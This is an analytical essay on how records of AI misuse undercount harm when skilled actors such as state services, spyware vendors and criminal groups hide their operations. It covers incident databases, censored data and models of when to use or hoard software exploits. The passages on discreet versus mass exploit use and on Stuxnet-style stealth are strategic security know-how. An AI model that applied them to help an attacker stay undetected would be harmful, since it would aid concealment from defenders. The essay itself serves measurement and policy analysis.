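# Hidden Harm: What Records of AI Misuse Miss When Capable Actors Profit from Secrecy

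## What does it mean for a harm signal to be censored?

Researchers, companies and governments track the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through records of incidents, such as databases of news reports, complaints that victims file with the police, and announcements by AI companies that they have closed abusive accounts. An observation like these is a harm signal when someone uses it to judge how much harm is occurring. Because every harm signal depends on people noticing events, it omits those that no one noticed. It usually also omits events that someone noticed but did not understand or had reason to keep quiet about.

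Some events are far more likely to surface than others. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) gathered 191 cases of misuse from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. In one case, a finance worker transferred $25 million to scammers who had used AI to impersonate several colleagues on a video call. A company notices a loss that large, and the case reached the press. Suppose instead that an intelligence service uses an AI model to break into another company's mail server and reads the correspondence for two years without damaging anything. No money is missing, and nobody has anything to report. The second company may well have suffered more harm, but the intrusion doesn't appear in the count of incidents.

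The count of recorded harms is censored in the statistical sense, meaning that some events are missing from it or only partly visible in it because of how people observe them. The chance that an event of a given kind is recorded is its detection probability, which depends heavily on who is behind the event. A capable actor, meaning a state service, surveillance vendor or criminal group with the skill and money to choose how visible its operations are, can lower this probability and often profits from doing so.

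### From event to entry

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters. It considers the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection to which contributors send mostly news articles, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which uses language models to sort news reports. Four of the filters operate before any database is involved.

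The first is detection, which requires someone to be able to see that harm occurred. The mail-server intrusion does not get past this step. The second is attribution, which means recognising that AI had a part in the harm. This is separate from working out who was responsible. A fraudulent email written by a language model looks to its recipient much like any other. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, Americans reported $8.6 billion in losses to investment scams in 2025, and the FBI could confirm AI's involvement for only $632 million of that, about 7%. iTnews interprets the gap as a sign that most victims cannot recognise the technology's role. That may be right, but the figure would also be 7% if AI had played no part in the other scams, and the complaints alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

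Third, a record of the event must exist and survive. A firm that deletes its server logs after thirty days will struggle to reconstruct a break-in it discovers more than two months later. Fourth, the record must reach someone who discloses it. Mengesha and colleagues mention terrorism-related incidents, which may be kept secret for reasons of national security.

The remaining two filters belong to the database. Somebody has to submit the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Chance plays a larger part here than one might expect, since 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions the AI Incident Database had received by the time of the study came from 123 named contributors, most of whom had apparently just read an article and sent it in.

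The chances of passing each filter multiply, so an event with an even chance at each of the first four has one chance in sixteen of passing them all. An actor who tampers with only one filter, say by wiping logs, lowers the event's overall chance of getting through. Epidemiologists face a similar but shorter series of filters. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, a comparison of methods for correcting disease statistics, separates sick people who never seek care from those who see a doctor but whose cases go unreported. These losses need different remedies, because a duty to report can recover the second group but not the first.

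Differences in disclosure can also make a conscientious vendor look worse than a secretive one. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), takes its largest block of entries from a single independent research site, and vendors with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in it than others. For this reason, it does not present any of its counts as an estimate of how often agents fail.

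### Censored, truncated, missing not at random

Statisticians also use "censored" in a narrower sense, for an item that is recorded but whose exact value is unknown. An engineer who replaces a working part as a precaution knows that it lasted at least until that day, but not how much longer it would have run. Truncation is a more severe loss, because an item that fails to meet some condition never enters the dataset. *Survival Models for Predictive Maintenance and Remaining Useful Life*, a review of methods for predicting equipment failure, illustrates truncation with a fleet of power transformers monitored since 1980. Transformers that failed before 1980 are missing from the data, so the data include only the more durable of the old units.

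Records of AI misuse are both censored and truncated. When the police uncover a fraud ring that has run for at least eight months and taken at least $3 million, its duration and takings are censored, since the true figures may be higher. A ring that nobody has uncovered is missing from the records entirely, which is truncation. An analyst can count the incomplete observations in censored data but can't tell how many cases truncation has removed. *Estimation of reinforced urn processes under left-truncation and right-censoring* states formally that if a value is visible only when it reaches some threshold, the data contain no information about the cases that fell short, and that the sample is highly biased where few cases reach the threshold.

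Missing cases matter more when they differ from the recorded ones. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, explain the standard terms using patients' health records. Blood pressure readings are missing completely at random if the patients without one are a random subset of all patients. They are missing at random, a confusing name for a weaker condition, if patients without a reading differ from the rest but other recorded facts fully explain the difference. For example, young, healthy people have their blood pressure taken less often, but among people of the same age and health, the missing readings may look like the recorded ones, and an analyst can fill the gaps. Data are missing not at random if the chance that a value is recorded depends on the value itself, even among patients who are otherwise alike. This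 can happen with weight, because a doctor is more likely to weigh a patient who looks overweight.

Covert operations fall under the third heading, because the skill that lets an intruder do serious damage also helps keep the intrusion off the record. The analyst is worse off than the doctor, who still knows the age and medical history of a patient whose weight is missing. An undiscovered intrusion has no file, so the analyst cannot sort the missing cases by type of actor and correct the figures for each group.

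Bhaskaran and Smeeth say that no test of the data can show which condition holds, because the question concerns values that nobody observed. A record of AI misuse therefore cannot show whether the hidden cases are few or many, or whether they are harmless or grave. Any claim about their number or severity needs support from outside the record.

### A floor under the harm

Mengesha and colleagues call a database count a hard lower bound, because the true harm cannot be smaller than the harm already on file, though it can be much larger. One of their case studies asks in how many conversations chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users who had come to them for support. For 2024, the AI Incident Database held two matching cases. The researchers estimated 2.4 million such conversations that year, based on OpenAI's published figures about its users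 and some assumptions about other chatbots. Most of those conversations would never make a news story, and a better database would not have closed the gap.

Recorded incidents give a reliable minimum only if each entry describes a real and separate event in which AI played the part alleged. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for the same kind of harm in 2025, they found 77 matches, but only three individual incidents remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the trend. In the AI Incident Database, 12 matches for 2025 implied between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all of them from two broad accounts: a statement by OpenAI about its users and a survey of harmful chatbot characters. The unit of counting also varies. *The Agent Incident Registry* gives one record to a whole malware campaign, however many victims it had.

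A count of zero is also a lower bound, and the least informative one. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts types of AI harm into phases, as health agencies do with epidemics. It calls the first phase "No Evidenced Occurrence" and tells readers to treat it as absence of evidence rather than evidence of absence.

### Two kinds of actor

A little arithmetic shows what unequal detection does to a record. For each kind of actor, take the true number of events, *N*, and the detection probability, *p*. The expected number of recorded events, *R*, is the product of the two, summed over all kinds of actor:

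*R* = *N*₁*p*₁ + *N*₂*p*₂ + …

Suppose there are only two kinds, low-skilled and capable. The figures below are invented.

| | True operations | Detection probability | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, low-skilled | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Year 1, capable | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| **Year 1, total** | **1,100** | | **202** |
| Year 2, low-skilled | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Year 2, capable | 300 | 1% | 3 |
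| **Year 2, total** | **1,300** | | **203** |

In the first year the record holds 202 cases, and capable actors account for about 1% of them, though their true share is 9%. Secrecy has therefore distorted the mix of cases as well as the total. With a 10% detection probability for everybody, the record would have been far too small, at 110 cases, but the capable actors' share would have been correct. The error in the share comes from the ratio between the two probabilities. There is one capable operation for every ten low-skilled ones, but a capable operation is a tenth as likely to surface, so the record contains one for every hundred.

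A single correction factor does not fix this. An analyst who knows that investigators catch a fifth of the familiar, low-skilled operations might multiply the 202 recorded operations by five. The result, 1,010, leaves out 90 of the 100 capable operations. If a capable operation also does ten times the damage of a low-skilled one, capable actors cause half of all harm but account for only 9% of recorded harm.

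This affects how to read Marchal and colleagues' finding that most reported misuse in 2023 and early 2024 took little technical expertise. They limit the finding to reported cases and acknowledge that covert operations may be underreported. Their dataset would look much as it does if sophisticated misuse had been rare in those years, but it could also look that way if such misuse had been several times as common and well hidden.

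Some biases in these records may make misuse look more common than it is. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) points out that the AI Incident Database reflects what journalists pay attention to, and suspects that it overrepresents deliberate misuse compared with less newsworthy harms, such as the side effects of using a working system in the wrong setting. The database may therefore overstate misuse as a whole while including very little of the misuse by the most skilled actors.

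### When a trend can mislead

In the second year of the example, the capable actors triple their operations and the probability of detecting each one halves. The true total rises by 200, but the recorded total rises by only one.

People who distrust the level of a count often trust its direction, on the reasoning that a flawed measure will at least be flawed in the same way each year. The condition under which they are right is easy to state. If the count is the true number times the detection probability, then growth in the count equals true growth multiplied by the change in detection:

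*R*₂ / *R*₁ = (*N*₂ / *N*₁) × (*p*₂ / *p*₁)

The last term disappears only when detection stays the same. For the capable actors in the table, true cases triple but the detection rate halves, so recorded cases grow only one and a half times, from two to three. Conversely, if investigators had become three times as good at finding capable operations, recorded cases would have risen from two to six even if the number of operations had not changed.

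Ecologists face this problem when they count animals. Gervasi, Brøseth and colleagues (2014), in *The risks of learning*, simulated a population that shrank by 63% in twenty years, with observers who counted dens or nests and always returned to the occupied sites they already knew. The observers got better at finding the animals as they learned the terrain, so their counts indicated growth for several years. The decline took six to thirteen years to show in the counts, depending on how easily the observers found new sites. In AI misuse, investigators likewise learn where to look, which inflates recent counts. But unlike the simulated animals, capable actors also learn from operations that others have bungled, which deflates the counts. The two effects may not balance.

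A trend in the recorded total is reliable only if the mix of actors holds steady, as well as each group's detection probability. Suppose the capable actors in the table triple their operations while each group's detection probability stays the same. The recorded total rises from 202 to 206, or 2%, while the true number of operations rises by 18%. The overall detection rate falls from about 18% to 16% because a larger share of operations now comes from the group that is harder to detect.

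Analysts can seldom check this against the truth, but they can for self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days, and Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AI Incident Database over 85 months. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months and at most four in any month, while companies reported as many as 22 collisions in a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction, to allow for late news coverage, produced no statistically significant relationship.

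This tests news coverage, not concealment. Small numbers weaken any correlation, and minor collisions are not newsworthy. Abraham and colleagues argue that informed people who read the individual entries could still tell when the main changes in who was operating cars in California occurred, so the entries contain information that the monthly totals lose. But the totals failed to follow the collisions even in this easy case, with few companies, all known to the state and required to report.

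### Harm, exposure and the decision not to classify

A count of harmful events can rise or fall without any change in how dangerous AI is, because detection has changed or because people use AI more or less. Mengesha and colleagues built their framework to separate changes in use from changes in danger. An analyst first fixes a precise question, which names the people or systems at risk, the situation that puts them at risk, the harm to count and the period. For each of two periods, the analyst then estimates harm (the number of harmful events) and exposure (the number of opportunities for such an event to occur), and divides harm by exposure to get harm per exposure.

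A trajectory gets one of four labels, depending on whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising or falling. It is Escalating if both are rising, Receding if both are falling, Mitigating if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling, and Concentrating if exposure is falling but harm per exposure is rising. In the self-harm study, harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while conversations in which users sought support rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The rate of bad responses therefore fell from 60% to about a third, and the trajectory was labelled Mitigating with medium confidence, even though total harm had grown by two thirds.

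Under the framework, an analyst who cannot make even a rough estimate from public data asks experts for a plausible range. The analyst abstains if the experts cannot agree or if the range spans more than a factor of 100. A question is also unclassifiable when the evidence cannot establish the direction of one of the trends.

Mengesha and colleagues chose "unclassifiable" when they asked how many large financial firms suffered data breaches from AI-enabled attacks. The best source, an annual report by the telecommunications company Verizon, showed breaches at large firms falling from 117 to 50 between two successive years, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers attributed the fall to noise and to changes in which organisations contributed data. No source sorted the breaches by AI involvement, so they had to assume that practically every sophisticated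 attack now used AI at some point. Exposure, meaning the number of attempted attacks, was even harder to measure because it included attacks that failed and attacks that nobody saw. Deepfake investment scams were also unclassifiable. The researchers concede that their approach, which assumes that risk builds up passively as people use AI, is hard to apply to intentional harms because attackers don't disclose what they do and failed attacks go unreported.

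That concession is in tension with another of their arguments. They write that when data are poor, a comparison between two periods is more robust than either estimate alone, because stable biases cancel out as long as the method of measurement stays fixed. This assumes that the last term in the growth equation equals one. The assumption is fair for the chatbot study, since people in distress do not adjust their behaviour to how OpenAI counts them. But a capable actor may adjust to the method of measurement, so the bias can change even when the method stays fixed.

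With the invented figures, the missing cases can change the label. Suppose exposure grew by 10% between the two years. On the recorded counts, 202 and 203, harm per exposure fell by about 9%, so the label is Mitigating. On the true counts it rose by about 7%, so the label is Escalating, which Mengesha and colleagues reserve for problems that demand an urgent response. They would probably have assigned neither label, since they treat a database count only as a minimum and have abstained on harms of this kind before. An analyst who accepted the argument about stable bias but ignored the rule about abstaining would have reported an improvement in the year that capable operations tripled.

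## Why do capable actors keep misuse secret, and when do they not?

Capable actors lower their chance of detection by choosing whom to attack, when, and how conspicuously, but staying hidden limits what they can gain. An intruder who copies only one executive's mail gives up anything of value in the rest of the network. Actors accept that loss when they would lose more by being discovered, usually because discovery would end the operation or ruin the tool behind it. A fraud stops making money once the victim notices it, and a propaganda campaign may lose its force once the audience learns who is behind it.

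The incentive for secrecy is clearest for exploits, which are working code or methods that take advantage of software flaws. The most valuable exploits use zero-days, flaws exploited before the vendor has released a patch. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, report that in 2024 Crowdfense, a company that acquires exploits, was offering $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days and up to $3 million for Chrome ones. The highest prices go to exploits that work reliably, are unlikely to be detected and are sold to only one buyer. An exploit loses much of its value when the vendor learns of the flaw and fixes it. The owner can use the exploit now and risk that loss, or keep it secret for later, which is called hoarding.

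### Stealth, persistence and stakes

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, turned this choice into a formula. They consider an actor with a "resource", meaning any way of exploiting a weakness in a particular target's computers. It may combine several zero-days or rely partly on an insider. Two probabilities describe it:

- Stealth, *S*, is the chance that the resource will still work in the next period (say, a year later) if the owner uses it now.
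- Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work in the next period if the owner does not use it now.

The stakes are what a successful use would be worth now, and they are higher in a war than in a quiet year. The owner knows today's stakes and how often high stakes occur, but not when they will next occur. The best policy is therefore to set a threshold, *T*, and use the resource whenever the stakes reach it.

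Let *q* be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, *G* the average gain when they do, and *w* a discount factor, so that *w* = 0.9 makes a gain next year worth 90% of the same gain today. The value of the resource, *V*, is then:

*V* = *q*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *q*)*wPV*

The first term covers periods in which the owner uses the resource, takes the gain and still has the resource afterwards with probability *S*. The second covers periods of waiting, when it survives with probability *P*. Solving for *V* gives:

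*V* = *qG* / [1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)]

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the formula with stakes set by the roll of a die, so each number from 1 to 6 is equally likely. They set *w* at 0.9 and stealth at half of persistence. If persistence is 0.1, the resource will probably be gone next year whatever the owner does, and the best policy is to use it on any roll. If persistence is 1, the best policy is to wait for a 4 or higher. The value is then 0.5 × 5 divided by 0.325, or about 7.7, compared with 6.4 for an owner who uses it on any roll.

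Greater stealth, unlike greater persistence, favours using a resource sooner, because an owner who can expect to use it again has little reason to save it. With persistence fixed at 0.8, the best threshold for use falls from 3 when stealth is 0.1 to 1 when stealth is 0.8. An owner does better to wait when enormous stakes arise only rarely, but a criminal who sells stolen card details faces constant stakes and does better to use the resource as soon and for as long as possible.

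A record that shows little misuse may therefore mean that the owner of an easily noticed tool is saving it, or that the owner of a stealthy one is using it regularly without being noticed. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by the attacks they see when stakes are low or moderate, since an attacker may be waiting for higher stakes.

One of their cases is Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It depended on four zero-days, which made its persistence low. If each had a 90% chance of lasting another year, for example, the chance of all four lasting would have been only 66%. Its designers worked hard on stealth. The worm sped up centrifuges in short bursts that damaged them without destroying them, hid the change from the control panel and erased itself afterwards. It escaped detection for 17 months and temporarily disabled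 about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges. The stakes were high because delaying Iran's enrichment was worth most before the country could build a weapon. Low persistence, good stealth and high stakes all favour immediate use, and the attackers did use the worm promptly.

The fit is less impressive than it looks because Axelrod and Iliev estimated these qualities after the event. A University of Kent academic objected that using the model requires guessing probabilities and measuring things that nobody can measure, including the effect of an attack. The model's predictions about direction are easier to defend than its numerical estimates.

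### Discreet use against mass use

The formula covers when to use a resource, but an owner must also decide how to use it. Suppose that a discreet use of an exploit earns 1 and has a 1% chance of exposing it, while a mass attack earns 10 and has a 50% chance. Suppose also that the stakes stay constant and that the owner uses the exploit once per period and does not discount future gains. The exploit then lasts, on average, for 100 discreet uses or two mass attacks, so discreet use earns 100 in total and mass attacks earn 20.

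Somebody else may also independently find a flaw that an actor is keeping secret, which is called rediscovery. If there is a 20% chance per period that somebody else finds the flaw and gets it fixed, a discreetly used exploit survives each period with probability 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, and one used for mass attacks survives with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The expected total gain is the gain per use divided by the chance of losing the exploit in each period.

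| | Gain per use | Total without rediscovery | Total with 20% rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discreet use | 1 | 1 / 0.01 = 100 | 1 / 0.208 ≈ 4.8 |
| Mass attack | 10 | 10 / 0.5 = 20 | 10 / 0.6 ≈ 16.7 |

Mass use is now the better choice, because rediscovery takes away nearly all the future uses that made patience worthwhile. It barely hurts the mass attacker, who expected to lose the exploit soon anyway.

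Suppose that 100 actors hold one such exploit each. While they are discreet, about one exploit is exposed per period. When rediscovery rises and they all switch to mass attacks, 50 are exposed in the first period. The best use of each exploit now yields 16.7 instead of 100, so visible attacks can rise sharply while secret exploits lose five-sixths of their value. The surge is brief unless the actors find new exploits. Forty of the 100 survive the first period and 20 of those are exposed in the second, so the number of visible attacks falls even though the actors are as aggressive as before.

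With these payoffs, the actor switches from discreet to noisy use when the chance of rediscovery between uses passes about 4.3%. That is 4.3% a year for someone who uses the exploit once a year, but about 41% a year for someone who uses it every month, because many discreet uses fit in before the flaw is likely to be found. Actors who can reuse an exploit quickly without being noticed therefore have the least reason to become noisy.

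### Whether AI is shortening the life of secrets

Axelrod and Iliev expected more bug-hunting to lower persistence, lead actors to use exploits sooner, and reduce exploit prices. Rediscovery appeared rare when they wrote. They cite a finding that, over three years, others independently rediscovered only 3% to 5% of the flaws found in Chrome and Firefox.

Willy Tarreau, a developer of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, says that the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and now receives five to ten a day (quoted in Willison, 2026). He says that most are correct and that some duplicate others every day, which "never happened before". Greg KH (2026) writes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that different groups report the same kernel flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

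Exploit sellers have noticed the incentive to act quickly. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) defines a "half-day" as a flaw that is unknown to the vendor but lies in software that AI models search heavily. A half-day is briefly worth as much as any zero-day, so buyers must deploy it quickly. D'Antoine runs an offensive-security company and has a commercial interest in how customers think about exploits, but the advice follows from the arithmetic above.

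It is less certain that the same thing is happening to the exploits that states hoard. Several people found the duplicate flaws on the Linux list using similar tools, and flaws that are easy for those tools to find will turn up more than once. *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, a forum post whose author disclaims a substantial background in security, gives three reasons why owners may not rush to use their exploits. AI may find different flaws from those that skilled people found and kept. The most important targets may be worth waiting for, even at some risk of losing the exploit. And an owner who expects AI to supply replacements has less reason to worry about the present stock. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, supports the last point. It says individual zero-days may lose strategic value as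 more actors find them, but states with large amounts of computing power could go further with specialised systems.

The owner of a zero-day loses nothing from its discovery until the discovery leads to a repair. Pesoli and colleagues argue that repairs are now limited by the effort needed to check reports and to review and release patches, which has not grown as fast as the supply of reports. The price prediction has not held up well either. In 2014 Axelrod and Iliev cited reports of prices above $100,000 for the most valuable zero-days, and by 2024 advertised prices were in the millions. Industry participants attributed the increase to vendors making their products harder to break into, which the formula leaves out.

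AI weakens one assumption behind such models. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle's Gambit* that earlier work, including Axelrod and Iliev's, treats each side's capability as fixed. If attackers and defenders rely on the same AI model, its release changes both sides' capabilities at once. Many exploits could then lose persistence on the same day, and an owner who expected the release would have a reason to use them beforehand.

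### Other people who keep the secret

Victims also help keep attacks secret. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, summarises their study of attacks on listed companies between 2010 and 2015. Shares fell by an average of 0.72% over the following month when a company disclosed an attack immediately, and by 3.56% when it kept quiet and outsiders discovered the attack. The researchers conclude that companies hide the more severe attacks. Investors may have been partly punishing the concealment, but the hidden attacks were also more severe when measured by the kind of data stolen, the number of records and the source of the breach. The researchers estimate that managers disclose once there is about a 40% chance that investors already believe an attack has happened. The study cannot show how many attacks never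 came to light.

Fear of lawsuits is probably the main motive for secrecy, and it affects which records exist at all. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. It found that lawyers who manage the response to a breach often refuse to give written material to insurers, regulators or the police, and increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report. If no report was written, a later duty to share it would recover nothing.

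Pressure to stay quiet about breaches appears to be common. Sussman (2026), in *Why Are So Many Security Professionals Keeping Breaches Quiet?*, describes a Bitdefender survey of 1,200 professionals. About half had experienced a breach or security incident in the past year, and 55.2% of those said someone had asked them to keep a breach confidential when it should have been disclosed. The survey does not show how many complied, and Bitdefender sells protection against breaches.

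Software vendors have a more defensible reason for secrecy, which is to protect users while they repair a flaw. By convention, a researcher who reports a flaw gives the vendor 90 days to repair it before publishing, with a possible 30 more. Landolt and colleagues explain that the delay protects users only if attackers do not already know of the flaw and would take longer to find it than the vendor takes to patch it. Linux maintainers no longer assume this for flaws found with AI. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. The project's rules now treat them as public.

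Intelligence services may know who carried out an attack and still say nothing. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the right balance*, which discusses how states publicly attribute cyber operations, lists protecting intelligence sources among the reasons for staying silent. If a government backs an accusation with evidence, the attacker may learn how it was being watched. A government may also want to hide how much it will tolerate, because an opponent that knew the limit could keep its operations just below it.

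### Reasons to be seen

Attackers sometimes want publicity. Shortly after Stuxnet came to light, Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco with malware that spread to 30,000 workstations. The company noticed promptly and finished its cleanup within four days. Errors in the code suggested haste. Axelrod and Iliev presume that Iran wanted to show audiences at home and abroad that it was not passive.

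Extortion groups use publicity as a threat, and may publish a victim's data or report the victim to regulators if it does not pay. Sussman also describes attackers who contact only the IT team and offer recovery and confidentiality for a price. If groups keep such promises, their publicly known victims will mostly be those who refused to pay, so a count of published victims will miss many of their successes.

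Other intruders give up secrecy because they need help. The hackers who stole 6.5 million encrypted passwords from LinkedIn published them, hoping fellow hackers would help crack them. LinkedIn then acknowledged the breach.

Legitimate researchers want money and credit, and often demonstrate their skills publicly. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that contestants at a hacking contest in May 2026 earned $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days, or about $28,000 per zero-day. The winning team won $505,000 and a title. The organiser, Trend Micro, says that most contestants used AI to develop their attacks. Some of the most skilled users of AI for hacking are therefore easy to find, although they are not misusing it.

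### When skill and invisibility part company

Capable attackers become visible when they have little to lose from exposure. Axelrod and Iliev describe the Chinese army's espionage against foreign companies as only moderately stealthy against vigilant targets, and often discovered. It could continue because many targets had weak defences or had not installed patches for known flaws. An attacker who uses a public flaw has no secret exploit to protect, and stolen passwords may be even cheaper. Skilled groups often choose these routes, as Pesoli and colleagues note, and save expensive exploits for targets that require them. The record may therefore include a group's routine work but miss its most damaging operation.

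Skilled attackers also make mistakes. Stuxnet spread beyond its target by accident, despite its designers' efforts to hide it. An attacker with little skill can still stay hidden if the victim keeps no logs or the victim's lawyers decide that nobody should write the incident down.

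## How much use and hoarding of software exploits goes uncounted?

Google publishes one of the most widely cited counts of exploited zero-days. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) lists 90 in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023, and reports signs that the yearly volume is stabilising.

An exploit enters this count only if an attacker uses it, somebody notices the attack and identifies the flaw, and the flaw becomes public. All 90 flaws in the 2025 data have patches. The count therefore excludes every exploit that its owner is saving and every exploit used without anyone noticing.

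Each year's figure also grows after publication, as investigators discover old attacks. Google first reported 97 for 2023 and 75 for 2024, and has since raised each by three. The 90 for 2025 is a first figure, so it is fairer to compare it with 75 than with 78. The revisions are small, which could mean that Google misses little or that most of what it misses is never discovered.

### Where the count is weakest

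Fourteen of the 90 zero-days affected edge devices, such as routers and security appliances that sit between an organisation's network and the internet. Charrier and colleagues warn that this is probably an undercount, because most edge devices do not run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers, which leaves defenders with less evidence. Just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to state espionage groups were in edge devices and security appliances, so the count is least complete for a type of target that some of the most capable actors prefer.

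Browser zero-days fell to less than 10% of the total, a historical low. Charrier and colleagues think that browsers have become harder to break into and that attackers have become better at hiding. The high prices of browser exploits fit both explanations, because better defences push prices up and a buyer who has paid millions has a strong reason to hide.

Some of the change in the yearly totals comes from how flaws are counted. Breaking into a modern phone can take three or more flaws used in sequence, and Google counts each one, so the same operation could add one to the count or three, depending on how much of the sequence researchers recover. Google counted 17 mobile zero-days in 2023, 9 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. The count rose in 2025 partly because researchers recovered more complete sequences, whereas they had sometimes found only a single flaw before.

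Google often cannot tell who used a zero-day. According to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026), it attributed 42 of the 90 zero-days it counted that year, and linked 18 of those definitely or probably to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware. For the first time, the vendors' total exceeded that of traditional state espionage groups, but the 48 unattributed zero-days could easily reverse that order. Google attributed five zero-days to North Korean groups in 2024 and none in 2025. Those groups may have stopped using zero-days, or some of the 48 may be theirs.

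Criminals who want a ransom eventually have to contact their victims. In late September 2025, Google began tracking a group that was emailing executives at many organisations, claiming to have stolen data from their Oracle business software. Charrier and colleagues trace use of a zero-day in that software to 9 August, weeks before a patch existed, and suspicious activity to 10 July. A spy using the same flaw would not have sent those emails, and the thefts might still be unknown.

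Intruders can also steal material that helps them find new exploits. In 2025, intruders linked to China used malware called BRICKSTORM to steal intellectual property, possibly including source code, from technology companies. Charrier and colleagues point out that the thieves could search this material for new flaws in the companies' products. Google would count any zero-days they found only after someone caught them in use, perhaps years later.

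### How long a secret lasts

*Before We Knew It*, a 2012 study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras, gives some idea of how long attackers can use a software flaw before the public learns of it. They used the security company Symantec's records of files seen on 11 million computers to check whether malicious files that exploited known flaws had been in circulation before those flaws became public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, and for 11 of them nobody had previously reported such attacks. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure.

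Observers at the time had therefore missed 61% of the zero-days in this small sample. The search could find only attacks on flaws that somebody later disclosed, so it left out any attack that was still secret in 2012. Long-running attacks were the most likely to be left out, so the true average was probably higher than 312 days. Bilge and Dumitras also found that the number of attacks on a flaw rose by a factor of up to 100,000 after disclosure. When the increase is that large, nearly all the visible attacks on a flaw happen after disclosure.

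Unused exploits don't appear in records of attacks, so counting them requires an owner willing to open a private collection. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) drew on rare access to one. In a conference talk on the study, Ablon (2017) said the data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The underlying flaws remained publicly unknown for an average of 6.9 years after first discovery. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, while another quarter stayed unknown for more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stock in a year.

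Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so their full lifetimes were unknown. Leaving them out would have made the average lifetime too short, so RAND used survival analysis, which estimates lifetimes from data that includes these incomplete cases.

The longer exploits stay secret, the more of them an organisation can hold at once. If it adds ten a year and they stay secret for 6.9 years on average, it will eventually hold about 69. If the average lifetime falls to three years, the stock shrinks to 30. Google's count would not show either figure, though it might rise during the transition if the organisation hurried to use exploits it expected to lose.

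Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found a much higher rate of rediscovery in *Taking Stock*, also published in 2017. They examined more than 4,300 flaws in software including Chrome, Firefox and Android, and estimated that at least two parties independently discovered 15% to 20% of them within a year.

Researchers dispute how far such a rate applies to the exploits that governments hold. Herr and colleagues used flaws reported for repair, which may be easier to find than those in a government's collection, and that would raise the rate. But vendors soon repair a reported flaw, which leaves little time for anyone else to report it and lowers the rate in the public data.

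RAND's rate has a larger gap because it includes a rediscovery only if the flaw became public. If a foreign service found the same flaw and kept it secret, the flaw would still look as if no one else had found it. The public reports miss such discoveries too. Neither study can therefore measure how much rival governments' secret collections overlap, which is what a government would most like to know before deciding to keep a flaw.

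Several groups can also have the same secret exploit without each discovering it. In July 2025 a criminal group with prominent members in Russia used a zero-day that other attackers were exploiting in the same period. The attackers might have found it separately, or they might have bought it from the same seller.

With the invented payoffs used earlier, a rediscovery rate of either 5.7% or 20% a year would push someone who uses an exploit once a year towards mass attacks, but not someone who can use it every month. RAND's data end in 2016, before AI models could usefully search code for flaws. Linux maintainers now receive duplicate reports, which suggests that rediscovery has since become more common, at least in software that many people examine with AI.

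### EternalBlue and the decision to keep a flaw

The best-known case of hoarding became public through a leak. The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, and that officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft. After learning that somebody had stolen the exploit, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online.

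In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware used the EternalBlue exploit to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and disrupted hospitals in England. In June, the NotPetya malware spread using EternalBlue and other methods, and caused damage that a White House assessment put at about $10 billion.

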